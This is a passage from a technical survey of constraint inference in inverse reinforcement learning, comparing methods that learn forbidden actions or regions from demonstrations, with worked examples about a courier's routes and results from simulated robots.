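where the $\tau_i$ are the $N$ demonstrations and $\pi_\theta$ is an agent that pursues the reward under the current constraints. Each update raises the feasibility of what the demonstrator did and lowers the feasibility of what the agent does. If everything starts out permitted, the agent takes the courier's short route on 87.9% of trips and the courier never does, so that route gets a push of −0.879. The long route gets a push of only −0.002. Another term in the objective pulls feasibilities towards 1, to keep the network from forbidding more than it needs to.

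Since $e^{R}\zeta = e^{R+\ln\zeta}$, a feasibility of 0.001 for the short route has the same effect on the likelihood as a penalty weight of 6.9. The network never outputs exactly zero, so formally it learns a finite penalty.

Inside each round of learning there is a second learning problem, because the gradient needs trips from an agent that obeys the latest constraints. Anwar and colleagues train that agent by solving

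$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi) - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big] - \alpha\Big),$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\mathcal{H}$ the entropy and $\alpha$ the very small budget. The multiplier $\lambda$ changes during learning, like the adjustable weight that Szepesvári recommends. To save time, the method reuses trips from an older agent for several updates and weights each step by the ratio of its new feasibility to its old one. It stops reusing them once the old and new agents differ too much. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* asks whether ordinary reward inference could replace these nested problems altogether.

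Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a rectangular track with rewards on certain tiles. An agent without constraints earned more reward by stepping back and forth on one tile than by driving round the track as intended, and the learned constraints stopped it from doing so. They also tested the method on two simulated robots, whose states are described by 18 and 113 numbers. Both robots move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden rule forbade going back more than three units. The method matched the expert's performance, as did a variant of imitation learning that received the same reward. The state spaces were large, but the rule was a single limit on one coordinate, so this robot experiment did not test the method on complicated forbidden regions.

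Like the original method, this one relies on a formula that is exact only when outcomes are certain, and it assumes that demonstrators obey the constraints.

### A price, a quota or a probability

Suppose now that the courier drives through the school zone on one trip in ten. Researchers have proposed several ways to learn from such a record, and each replaces "never" with a different, weaker condition.

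*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) replaces the rule with a penalty subtracted from the nominal reward. The penalty is a weighted sum of the features of each step, with weights fitted by maximum-entropy IRL. For a courier who enters the zone on a tenth of trips, the best-fitting penalty is about 4.2 minutes.

Glazier and colleagues also convert penalties into probabilities that something is forbidden. If $c$ is the penalty and $\sigma$ is a pooled standard deviation of the rewards with and without constraints, the probability is

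$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c-\sigma)/\sigma}}.$$

They want small penalties to have small probabilities, but this formula gives a penalty of zero a probability of 27%. Their best cut-off for calling something a hard constraint was 60%, or a penalty of about $1.4\sigma$. With that cut-off, their method produced fewer false constraints than Scobee and Sastry's on the original 9-by-9 grid when there were few demonstrations, and about as many when there were more.

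They then tested soft constraints on random grids, with a penalty of 4 for an ordinary move and 50 for each violation. The method recovered these constraints well, even when actions failed a tenth of the time. But with these penalties, a demonstrator would make up to 12 extra moves to avoid a violation. On a small grid that almost rules out deliberate violations, so most of them must have come from failed actions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about demonstrators who sometimes judge a violation worthwhile.

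Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, instead learn a quota, which is a budget for expected cost, such as a limit of three units of energy per trip on average. The reward is known and the budget is fixed in advance. Fixing the budget loses no generality, because doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the rule unchanged.

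Their procedure alternates between finding the best policy within the budget and adjusting the cost function $c$. The adjustment makes the cheapest policy found so far as costly as possible while keeping the expert within the budget:

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ J^{\pi}(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^{\pi_E}(c)\le \alpha$$

Here $\Pi$ is the collection of earlier policies, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $J^\pi(c)$ is the expected total cost of $\pi$. Policies with a higher return than the expert's gradually become infeasible. Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with the expert's behaviour, provided that no other policy has the same return as the expert's. This is a strong condition, because different mixtures of routes can have the same average return. A courier who takes the short route on 10% of trips and the middle route on the rest averages −5.8, as does one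 who takes the short route on 70% of trips and the long route on 30%. The practical algorithm averages over all the earlier policies instead of searching for the one with the lowest expected cost. This loses the guarantee, although the algorithm still converged in their experiments.

A penalty and a quota can fit the same trips but predict different behaviour on a new task. Suppose a customer offers a bonus of 10 for a delivery on the short route. With a penalty of 4.2, the model predicts that the courier will drive through the zone on more than 99.9% of trips. With a quota of one trip in ten, the rate stays at one in ten however large the bonus is. Both models explain the violations as choices rather than mistakes, made either because the short route was worth the penalty or because the quota allowed them.

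Bayesian methods can treat bans as absolute while representing the observer's uncertainty about which bans exist. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) infers a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single best set. To use imperfect demonstrations, the model must give violations some probability even when the ban exists. Otherwise, one violation would reduce the ban's probability to zero, just as it rules out a ban in the original method.

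For example, suppose the observers start with a 10% belief that a rule forbids entering the zone. They assume that a courier under this rule would still break it on one trip in ten, and they expect a courier without it to take the short route through the zone on 87.9% of trips. Their belief in the rule is 41% after three trips with one violation and 97% after five trips with one violation. Someone still has to decide how probable a rule must be before a robot treats it as binding. The observers also had to assume the violation rate under the rule, which in this example affects the result considerably when there are few trips.

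In the workshop paper *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar note that the approach can also use incomplete trips and even unconnected state-action pairs. Observers could therefore learn from cameras at a few junctions without following the courier all the way. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024), Papadimitriou and Brown later infer constraints from groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked from better to worse. According to the thesis *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, this avoids computing a new policy at each step and can handle violations of different severity. The person doing the ranking must be able to tell a bad violation from a slight one, which requires less than knowing the rule but more than recording trips.

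### The 2022 benchmark

These methods were hard to compare because each group built its own test environments and produced its own demonstrations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) offered a common set. It has five simulated robot tasks with limits on where the robot may go, highway driving with limits on speed and distance to other cars, and grid worlds in which one can see the recovered constraints.

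The highway scenes come from recordings of real traffic, but the demonstrations come from trained agents. Nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, so constraints inferred from their driving could not be checked against a correct answer. Liu and colleagues therefore chose the constraints themselves, trained the agents to respect them, and recorded the trips without violations. Users can also add the violating trips back to see how much they worsen the results.

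The benchmark measures the probability that the learned policy violates a constraint during a trip and the reward it collects before its first violation. Both measure the agent's behaviour, so a method that infers the wrong constraints can still score well if they happen to produce good driving.

It came with four baseline methods. One trains a classifier to tell the expert's trips from the agent's, another adapts imitation learning, and a third is the method of Anwar and colleagues. The fourth, variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), was new. It extends the Bayesian idea to large continuous spaces by using a neural network that outputs a Beta distribution for each feasibility instead of a single number. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a mean of 0.5, but the first is uniform from 0 to 1, as if nothing were known, and the second is concentrated near 0.5. VICRL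 fits these distributions to the demonstrations while keeping them close to a prior.

### Human demonstrations in 2026

A test with human demonstrations gave much less encouraging results than the early simulations. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded 40 keyboard-controlled demonstrations without safety violations for each of four simulated tasks. They compared their own algorithm, SafeQIL, with VICRL and the method of Anwar and colleagues. All three algorithms receive the reward but not the safety costs.

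SafeQIL doesn't try to recover a set of constraints. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability $p$ that a state is like those in the demonstrations, and gives the agent a mixture of the task reward $r$ and a penalty for unfamiliarity:

$$p\,r + (1-p)\ln p$$

If $p$ is 0.5, a task reward of 1 shrinks to about 0.15. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the human's action in a similar demonstrated state. This keeps the agent from pursuing a large reward into states that no one has shown to be safe.

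The table gives the average reward and safety cost per episode. Papadopoulos and Vouros ran Anwar and colleagues' method with two groups of settings, and the table shows results from the group with the lower safety cost.

| Task (reward / cost) | No constraints | Anwar and colleagues | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 27.5 / 49.2 | −0.5 / 42.8 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
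| Circling | 58.8 / 392.2 | 8.2 / 34.1 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Pressing buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −15.8 / 145.9 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Pushing an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | 1.2 / 178.8 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

No learned agent avoided safety costs entirely in any task, although every human demonstration did. SafeQIL had a lower cost than the method of Anwar and colleagues in every task, but VICRL had the lowest cost in three of the four. In two of those three, VICRL also earned far less reward than SafeQIL. Every method was run with only three random seeds, and some averages are very uncertain: SafeQIL's average cost in the button-pressing task was 70.1, with a standard deviation of 73.0. In the goal-reaching task, removing SafeQIL's limit on the value of unfamiliar actions lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0 but made it vary more between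 seeds.

Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of the tasks. In the pushing task, the human earned five times as much reward as an agent that ignored safety. Even so, these results do not support relying on any of the three methods to enforce a hard constraint. SafeQIL also has no explicit ban that an engineer could inspect. It treats unfamiliarity as a sign of danger, so it would lower the value of a courier's long route just because nobody had driven it.

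Shah and colleagues, also in 2026, make nearly the opposite assumptions. Their constraints are explicit and absolute, and every demonstrator obeys them, but the rewards are unknown and differ between demonstrators. Each of $K$ types of traveller has its own weights $w_k$ for features such as grass and rocks. With $q_k$ as the share of type $k$, the probability of a permitted trip is

$$P(\xi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, \frac{e^{w_k^\top \phi(\xi)}}{Z(C,w_k)}.$$

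The algorithm estimates the probability that each trip came from each type, refits each type's weights to the trips weighted by those probabilities, and then greedily adds bans that raise the likelihood of all the trips together. It repeats these steps several times. The user must supply $K$ and the list of features.

On a 5-by-5 grid, the constraints recovered by Shah and colleagues' method had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for that of Anwar and colleagues. Modelling several types of traveller seems to explain little of this advantage. When Shah and colleagues fitted a single type to trips made by two types, the error averaged 0.027 over 50 repetitions. It was 0.023 when they fitted two types, and the standard deviation was above 0.03 in both cases.

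Learning the reward and the constraints together also makes it harder to tell them apart. In their experiment, water was both the forbidden terrain and a weighted feature of the reward. A ban would explain why no traveller entered the water, but so would a strong dislike of getting wet. The algorithm inferred both negative weights on water and bans on the water cells. If the weight had become negative enough before the search for bans began, the model would have predicted so few trips through the water that adding a ban would have barely changed the likelihood.

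## What a better path not taken proves and leaves open

The likelihood methods rely on a model of how often people take a worse route than the best one available. Observers need no probabilities if they assume that the courier always takes the fastest permitted route. The courier declined the short route even though it would have saved two minutes, so something on it must be forbidden. The long route is slower than the one the courier took, so the courier's not taking it is no evidence that anything on it is forbidden.

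This argument proves more than a likelihood does, but it doesn't show which part of the short route is forbidden. It could be the whole road or a single junction.

### From better paths to forbidden cells

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned the argument into an algorithm for robots. A demonstrator performs several tasks that share one unknown constraint. The learner knows the reward for each task, how the robot moves and what its controls can do. Any path that satisfies all the known constraints and has a higher reward than the demonstration must break the unknown one.

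In a continuous space there are infinitely many better paths, so the algorithm samples them with a method called hit-and-run. It treats a whole path as a single point, picks a random direction, and moves a random distance in that direction without leaving the set of better paths. Over many repetitions, the samples cover the set evenly.

The algorithm then divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ a value $O(z)$, which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. Every demonstration $\xi$ and every cheaper path $\xi'$ adds a condition:

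$$\sum_{z \in \xi} O(z) = 0 \qquad\qquad \sum_{z \in \xi'} O(z) \ge 1$$

Many assignments usually satisfy all the conditions. To find which cells must be forbidden, the algorithm marks one undecided cell at a time as permitted and checks whether any assignment still works. If none does, the cell must be forbidden. With only these two kinds of condition, that happens exactly when some better path crosses the cell and all the other cells on that path are known to be permitted. Otherwise, every better path through the cell also crosses another cell that could be forbidden instead.

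### Twelve cells by hand

Suppose a map has rows A to C and columns 1 to 4. The courier moves between neighbouring cells, never diagonally, and each move takes a minute.

On a trip from B1 to B4, the courier goes up and along the top row, which takes five minutes, so all six cells on that route are permitted. The only faster route is straight along row B, which takes three minutes, so B2, B3 or both must be forbidden. The six undecided cells allow 64 combinations of bans, and this condition leaves 48.

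The courier next drives from A2 to C2 through A1, B1 and C1, which takes four minutes. Going straight down through B2 would have taken two. Since A2 and C2 are permitted, B2 must be forbidden. That alone explains the detour on the earlier trip, so B3 may be open, and eight combinations remain possible.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
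| B | permitted | forbidden | undecided | permitted |
| C | permitted | permitted | undecided | undecided |

If the courier had driven straight through B2 instead, that would have proved a ban on B3, because B2 would be permitted and only B3 could explain the detour along the top row.

Chou and colleagues worked through a larger example, a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstrations, there were $2^{25}$ possible forbidden sets, or about 34 million. Ruling out sets that contained a cell the demonstrator visited left 262,144 after one demonstration and 256 after four. Also using the better paths not taken reduced these numbers to 11,648 and 3. All three remaining sets include six of the eight unvisited cells and at least one of the other two. No task has a better path through only one of those two cells, so further demonstrations of this kind cannot determine which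 of the three sets is correct.

Changing a short stretch of a demonstrated path gives more precise evidence than changing a long one. If the algorithm replaces a single point and the new path is better under the objective, the new point must be forbidden. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) uses the same method but describes the constraint with a few parameters instead of a grid, because the number of grid cells grows too quickly with the number of dimensions.

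### The inside of a forbidden area

Suppose the forbidden area is a three-by-three block of cells surrounded by open streets. Any route through the middle cell also crosses at least one of the outer cells in the block. Those cells are forbidden too, so no demonstration will show that they are permitted. The observers therefore can't determine whether the middle cell is forbidden, however many trips they record.

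On the courier's map, the demonstrations cannot prove that any particular outer cell is forbidden. A route that clips only a corner of the block takes as long as the route around that corner, so it is never better. A route through the middle of a side has to cross a second forbidden cell.

Chou and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If a robot moves at most a distance $\Delta x$ per step, demonstrations can prove a point forbidden only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the forbidden area. If the robot moves continuously, they can prove only the edge itself forbidden. The cost function can further reduce what demonstrations prove. When cost is path length, a robot that drives straight along a wall reveals nothing about the wall, because no path is shorter than a straight line.

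For another car, the undecided interior hardly matters if observers know where the edge is, since the car would have to cross the edge to get inside. It does matter for a delivery drone, which could land in the middle. To fill in the interior, Chou and colleagues add an assumption, such as that neighbouring cells tend to have the same status. This made the recovered areas more accurate in their experiments, but the result is no longer guaranteed.

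A constraint on a feature, such as slope, can be much easier to recover than a constraint on places. In one test, a simulated robot had to avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. A single drive over hilly ground recovered the limit exactly, on a scale with steps of 0.005, because all places with the same slope count as one cell.

The certainty also depends on how close to optimal the demonstrator is. If a demonstration may cost up to a fraction $\delta$ more than the best permitted path, we can infer only that paths costing less than $1/(1+\delta)$ times as much as the demonstration are forbidden. If a courier who may be 10% slower than necessary takes six minutes, the best permitted route takes at least about 5.5 minutes, so the four-minute route must be forbidden. If the courier may be 50% slower, the best permitted route could take four minutes, so the detour doesn't show that the four-minute route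 is forbidden.

Chou and colleagues also recorded people steering a simulated car. They treated a path as certainly forbidden if its cost was below 90% of the demonstration's. Above that, they lowered the probability steadily as the cost rose, reaching zero when it equaled the demonstration's. The recovered area was less accurate than in any of their other experiments.

### Where a path touches its limits

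For smooth problems, calculus can replace the search for better paths. Suppose a driver wants to stop a delivery van as close to a door as possible. The driver tries to minimize $x^2$, where $x$ is the van's distance from the door in metres, but stops at $x=2$. The slope of $x^2$ there is 4, so moving closer would still reduce it, and something must be preventing the driver from doing so.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this idea in general. If $x$ minimises a cost $J$ subject to a constraint $g(x)\le 0$, then under mild conditions there is a multiplier $\lambda$ such that

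$$\nabla J(x) + \lambda \nabla g(x) = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, g(x) = 0.$$

The multiplier measures how quickly the objective would improve if the constraint were relaxed. By the last equation, it can be nonzero only where the path touches the constraint's boundary, at $g(x)=0$. For the van, a barrier two metres from the door is the constraint $2-x\le 0$, and the first equation becomes $4-\lambda=0$, so $\lambda=4$. If the van had stopped at the door, the slope and the multiplier would both be zero, and the stop would be no evidence of a barrier.

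These conditions hold even if the demonstrator has only found a path that small changes cannot improve, but we can infer less from them. We can infer that the van cannot move slightly closer to the door, but not that a spot one metre from the door is also forbidden.

*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) uses the conditions to find straight boundaries of the form $c^\top x \le d$. In a plane, two points of contact determine the line, and any other point on the path shows which side is permitted. In $n$ dimensions, $n$ independent points of contact are enough. But observers seldom know how many boundaries there are or where the path touches them.

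Papadimitriou and Li therefore look for the boundary and multipliers that come closest to satisfying the KKT conditions. They minimize the sum of the squared errors in the equations, plus a small term that keeps the numbers from growing too large. Finding the multipliers with the boundary fixed is a least-squares problem, and so is finding the boundary with the multipliers fixed, so the algorithm alternates between the two. It always converges, but not necessarily to the best solution. Like Scobee and Sastry's method, it adds one constraint at a time and stops when another would make little difference.

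Papadimitriou and Li tested their method on a point moving in a plane with two straight boundaries. From ten demonstrations, it recovered most of the permitted region. They compared it with the method in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020), which also uses the KKT conditions. That method identified only rectangles around the demonstrated paths as permitted, and the two methods misclassified similar shares of the forbidden region as permitted. The comparison favours Papadimitriou and Li's method, which assumes straight boundaries like those in the test. In a robot-arm simulation, their method still worked when the arm followed its optimal path only roughly.

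They also chose starting positions from which the paths would run into the boundaries. A demonstration that never touches a constraint provides little information about it.

### Asking for the right trip

On the map of twelve cells, an observer who can choose the next trip should ask the courier to drive from A3 to C3. If the courier goes straight through B3, that cell is permitted, and if the courier takes any detour, it is forbidden.

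*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) automates this choice for continuous spaces. It represents the unknown constraint by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate at every point and the uncertainty of that estimate. Wherever a demonstration touches the boundary, the constraint function is zero and the KKT conditions determine which way it slopes. The uncertainty is small near these points and grows with distance.

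The algorithm draws several plausible constraints from this distribution and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. It then looks for a start and a goal whose best connecting path would press against the boundary at that point. If the forbidden area bulges outwards there, the start and goal should lie on either side of the bulge. If the boundary curves inwards, a search at right angles to the boundary works better. The algorithm tries both because which case applies is unknown.

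Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated vehicle and three obstacles, their method correctly classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of 2,500 test points, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% for random choice. For a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, it reduced the error rate from 5.8% to 0.8%. Most of the improvement for the vehicle was near the edges of the obstacles. The method also made fewer errors with a real seven-jointed robot arm, but Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for it because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

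In the simulations, an optimiser produced every demonstration, so the paths pressed against the boundaries as they should. People would be less exact. They might also sometimes have to refuse to give a demonstration, because the algorithm can only estimate whether a start or goal is permitted, and for most of them it required an estimated probability of only 55%.

### Simulated shortcuts in place of unsafe data

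All these methods require a known model of the robot's movement to work out which other paths it could have taken. Zhang and colleagues instead train a model on the demonstrations, then use it to simulate shortcuts that the robot never has to try.

The algorithm takes a short stretch of a demonstration, adds random noise to the controls, and simulates the next $H$ steps. It compares the result with a simulation of the original controls, scoring each by

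$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H V(\text{final state}),$$

where $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$ and $V$ estimates the reward still to come after the last simulated step. Without $V$, a fast road leading away from the customer could look like an improvement. If the altered stretch scores higher, the algorithm treats it as evidence of a constraint.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a stretch must contain at least one forbidden step, provided that the demonstration is the best permitted trip and that both the model and $V$ are exact. If every step were permitted, following the stretch and then continuing in the best permitted way would beat the demonstration. In practice, the algorithm learns the model and $V$ only from permitted behaviour but uses them to evaluate places where nobody has driven. If the model wrongly predicts a shortcut there, the algorithm infers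 a false constraint.

The proof shows only that at least one step on the stretch is forbidden, but the training raises the average constraint value over the whole stretch. Zhang and colleagues justify this with a check in which many of the steps on such stretches were forbidden. They combine this signal with the KKT conditions, which they apply to one step at a time because training on whole trajectories was unstable.

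In four simulated mazes, the researchers divided the overlap between the true and predicted forbidden areas by the total area the two cover. This ratio averaged 0.707 for the new method and 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also trains on trips that may break the constraint. For every method, the researchers labelled the 15% of positions with the highest scores as forbidden, so the test measures how well each method locates the forbidden area but not how well it estimates the area's size.

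On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE but did not eliminate them, even though the constraints were supposed to be absolute. One four-legged robot broke the constraint on 2.8 of every 1,000 steps instead of 87.5, and a hopping robot on 17.6 instead of 110.6.

When the form of a constraint is known, the KKT conditions can be used to recover the constraint from one demonstration. For two robots with a wall at position −3, Zhang and colleagues estimated the wall's position as −2.98 and −2.05. The demonstration that gave −2.05 satisfied the optimality conditions less closely.

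### A cap of three quarters

In the cases so far, the observer knows the reward and infers the constraint. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the opposite case, in which the observer knows the constraint and infers the reward. If the constraint is active, meaning that the behaviour reaches its limit exactly, even unlimited data leave part of the reward undetermined.

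The example has one state and two actions. Action 1 has a reward of 0 and action 2 has a reward of 2, but the demonstrator may choose action 2 at most three quarters of the time. The demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model, so without the cap it would choose action 2 with probability $e^{g}/(1+e^{g})$, where $g$ is the reward of action 2 minus the reward of action 1.

| Reward gap | Share of action 2 without the cap | Share with the cap |
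|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 75% |

Observers who see action 2 three quarters of the time and know about the cap can conclude only that the gap is at least $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, so they can't distinguish the true gap of 2 from a much larger one. Observers who don't know about the cap would wrongly conclude that the gap is exactly $\ln 3$. If the cap were 90%, the demonstrator would choose action 2 on 88.1% of occasions, so the cap would have no effect and observers could recover the gap of 2.

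In general, under the maximum-entropy model, the rewards that fit the observed behaviour $\mu$ are

$$r \in \nabla f(\mu) + \mathcal{U} + \Big\{ \sum_{i\ \text{active}} k_i \Psi_i \;:\; k_i \ge 0 \Big\}.$$

The term $\nabla f(\mu)$ is one reward that explains the behaviour without any constraint. The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains reward changes that never affect behaviour, such as adding the same amount to every reward, or adding a bonus for reaching a place and subtracting it on leaving. The last set is a cone containing every non-negative multiple of the cost $\Psi_i$ of each active constraint. In the example, the cost is 1 for action 2 and 0 for action 1, so the reward for action 2 can be increased by any amount.

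In the extreme case of a complete ban on the short route, we cannot tell from the courier's behaviour whether that route would have saved two minutes or two hours.

This matters if the constraint later changes, because a demonstrator with a gap of 2 and one with a gap of 10 behave differently once the cap is removed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the data must determine a learned reward up to a constant for it to give the right behaviour under every possible budget and under small changes to how the world works. The data can do this only if the observers restrict the rewards they consider.

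The researchers illustrate this on a grid of 36 cells with budgets for entering two areas. When the reward could be non-zero only on the 20 border cells, the method recovered it almost exactly, and the policy remained right after the researchers lifted the budgets. When the reward could be non-zero on all 36 cells, the policy lost 0.0017 per step after the budgets were lifted, counting the bonus for randomness. Ordinary IRL, which ignores the budgets, lost 0.29 with the restricted reward and 0.59 with the unrestricted one. These results use the demonstrator's exact behaviour, so they do not include errors from limited data.

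### A cap explained as a penalty

Observers usually know neither the reward nor the constraint completely, so either could explain the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for demonstrators of this kind, any expected-cost budget produces the same behaviour as some penalty. For example, a reward gap of 2 with the cap at three quarters is indistinguishable from the same gap with no cap and a penalty of 0.90 on action 2, which reduces the gap to $2-0.90=1.10$. As with the courier's quota and penalty, the two explanations predict different behaviour once the task changes.

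The problem is just as bad for a hard constraint and a perfect optimiser, because any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward. When the twelve-cell method marks a cell as certainly forbidden, that certainty depends on already believing that the courier obeys bans. The same trips would also fit a three-minute penalty for entering B2. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost for this reason. They note that once a constraint can be a penalty, it is unclear whether a detour avoids the penalty or improves the path in some other way.

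Suppose the van's target is $a$ metres from the door and its cost is $(x-a)^2$. A stop at two metres fits either a target of exactly two metres with no barrier, or a barrier at two metres with any target closer to the door. The 2020 method for uncertain costs searches for pairs of costs and constraints that together satisfy the KKT conditions, but it cannot choose between pairs that all do. Several vans with different jobs would provide better evidence. If they all stop at exactly two metres, a barrier is a much simpler explanation than all of them happening to have the same target.

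### Ten goals in one maze

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, build a method around this idea. The method takes the reward of each task as given and looks for one constraint that all the demonstrators obey. Their example is a kitchen robot, which should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

They describe learning as a game between two players. One chooses a policy $\pi^k$ for each task $k$ that earns as much reward as possible within the current constraint. The other chooses a cost function $c$ that the learned policies incur and the experts $\pi_E^k$ avoid. With $J(\pi,r)$ for the expected return of a policy, the game for $K$ tasks is

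$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\ \max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K \ge 0}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ J(\pi_E^k,\, r^k-\lambda^k c) - J(\pi^k,\, r^k-\lambda^k c) \Big].$$

Each task has its own multiplier $\lambda^k$, which makes $c$ a constraint rather than a fixed penalty with the same weight in every task. If one customer offers a large bonus for using the school zone, that task's multiplier can rise until the penalty outweighs the bonus.

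For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that the game yields a policy that earns at least as much as the expert, with violations that exceed the expert's by an amount that shrinks as the game goes on. The expert need not be optimal, but the true constraint must be among the candidates. The learned constraint can still be far too strict. If the learner tries every road with some probability, the player who chooses the constraint gains by forbidding every road that the expert didn't use, including the courier's long route. A delivery to a second customer who lives on the long route would show that the route is permitted.

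To determine the constraint completely, Kim and colleagues require as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must use up the constraint budget. A map with 100 states and four actions would therefore need 400 experts. Their proof still has a gap, because it relies on differences between experts. Those differences stay the same if every cost rises by the same constant, so the budget is needed to determine that constant.

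They regard complete recovery of the constraint as the wrong goal, since a robot needs to know the constraint only where its tasks might take it. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, enough old tasks guarantee that the learned policies are, on average, nearly as safe and rewarding as the experts. The number of old tasks needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints, but halving the allowed error quadruples it. Because the guarantee covers only the average, it allows serious violations on rare tasks, which a ban would not.

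In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach ten different goals in a maze. It could pass through the walls, with a penalty for each step inside them, so the walls were the constraint to learn. A network trained on one goal inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate network for each goal and combining the results also failed. A single network trained on all ten goals recovered the maze approximately, and the policies matched the experts' reward and violations. The policies were tested on the same ten goals, so the experiment shows that training on the tasks together helps, but it doesn't measure safety on new goals.

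### If everything unseen is off limits

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid having to separate rewards from constraints by never estimating the rewards. They assume only that the demonstrations are safe, and permit only combinations of them.

One method summarises each demonstrated policy by its expected feature totals. If the constraint limits an expected cost that is a weighted sum of these features, any average of safe policies is also safe. The permitted set is therefore the convex hull of the demonstrations, which contains every average of them. Within this set, the robot can pursue any new reward.

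Suppose one safe policy spends six minutes driving, all on main roads, and another spends ten, all on side streets. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives an average of three minutes on main roads and five on side streets, which is also safe. But the method rejects a route with three minutes on each, because it isn't an average of the two demonstrations. A rule that only limited a weighted total of the minutes on each type of road, with no negative weights, would permit this route. The method doesn't assume that the rule has this form, so it can't use this fact to accept the route.

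Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to such combinations may do very badly on a new task. Their method can permit routes that nobody has demonstrated, but only because they supply the rewards and a suitable class of constraints. If that class is wrong, their guarantees no longer hold. Lindner and colleagues need neither the rewards nor a class of constraints to keep the robot safe.

On the map of twelve cells, the disagreement concerns B3, C3 and C4, which the courier has neither visited nor been shown to avoid. A robot that treats every unvisited cell as unsafe would stay out of all three. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson propose keeping a probability for every constraint that still fits the demonstrations. Their planner weighs the time a route would save against the chance that it is forbidden,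 and updates the probabilities with what the robot observes on the way.

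## Learned constraints in new tasks and environments

Engineers infer constraints mainly to reuse them in new situations. A robot could repeat the courier's old trips just by copying them. On a new trip, a penalty that was heavy enough on the old map may be too light to keep the robot from breaking the rule, while a ban still holds. Transfer is therefore the practical test of whether a method has learned a constraint or only a penalty. Researchers disagree about whether a method has to treat constraints and penalties differently during learning.

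### Absorbing the multiplier

For a single task with a known reward $r$ and an expert policy $\pi_E$, Kim and colleagues' game nests three problems inside one another:

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\, r-\lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r-\lambda c)\big].$$

The two outer problems are to choose the cost and the multiplier that bring the difference between the expert and the best policy as close to zero as possible. Suppose $c$ counts the courier's trips through the school zone. With $\lambda=0$, the short route is two minutes faster than the courier's middle route, so the difference is −2. With $\lambda=1$ it is −1, and for $\lambda \geq 2$ it is zero.

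Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the middle problem. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 2 has the same effect as a cost of 2 with a multiplier of 1. If the learner may choose any non-negative multiple of every cost it considers, the multiplier can become part of the cost:

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\, r-c) - J(\pi,\, r-c)\big]$$

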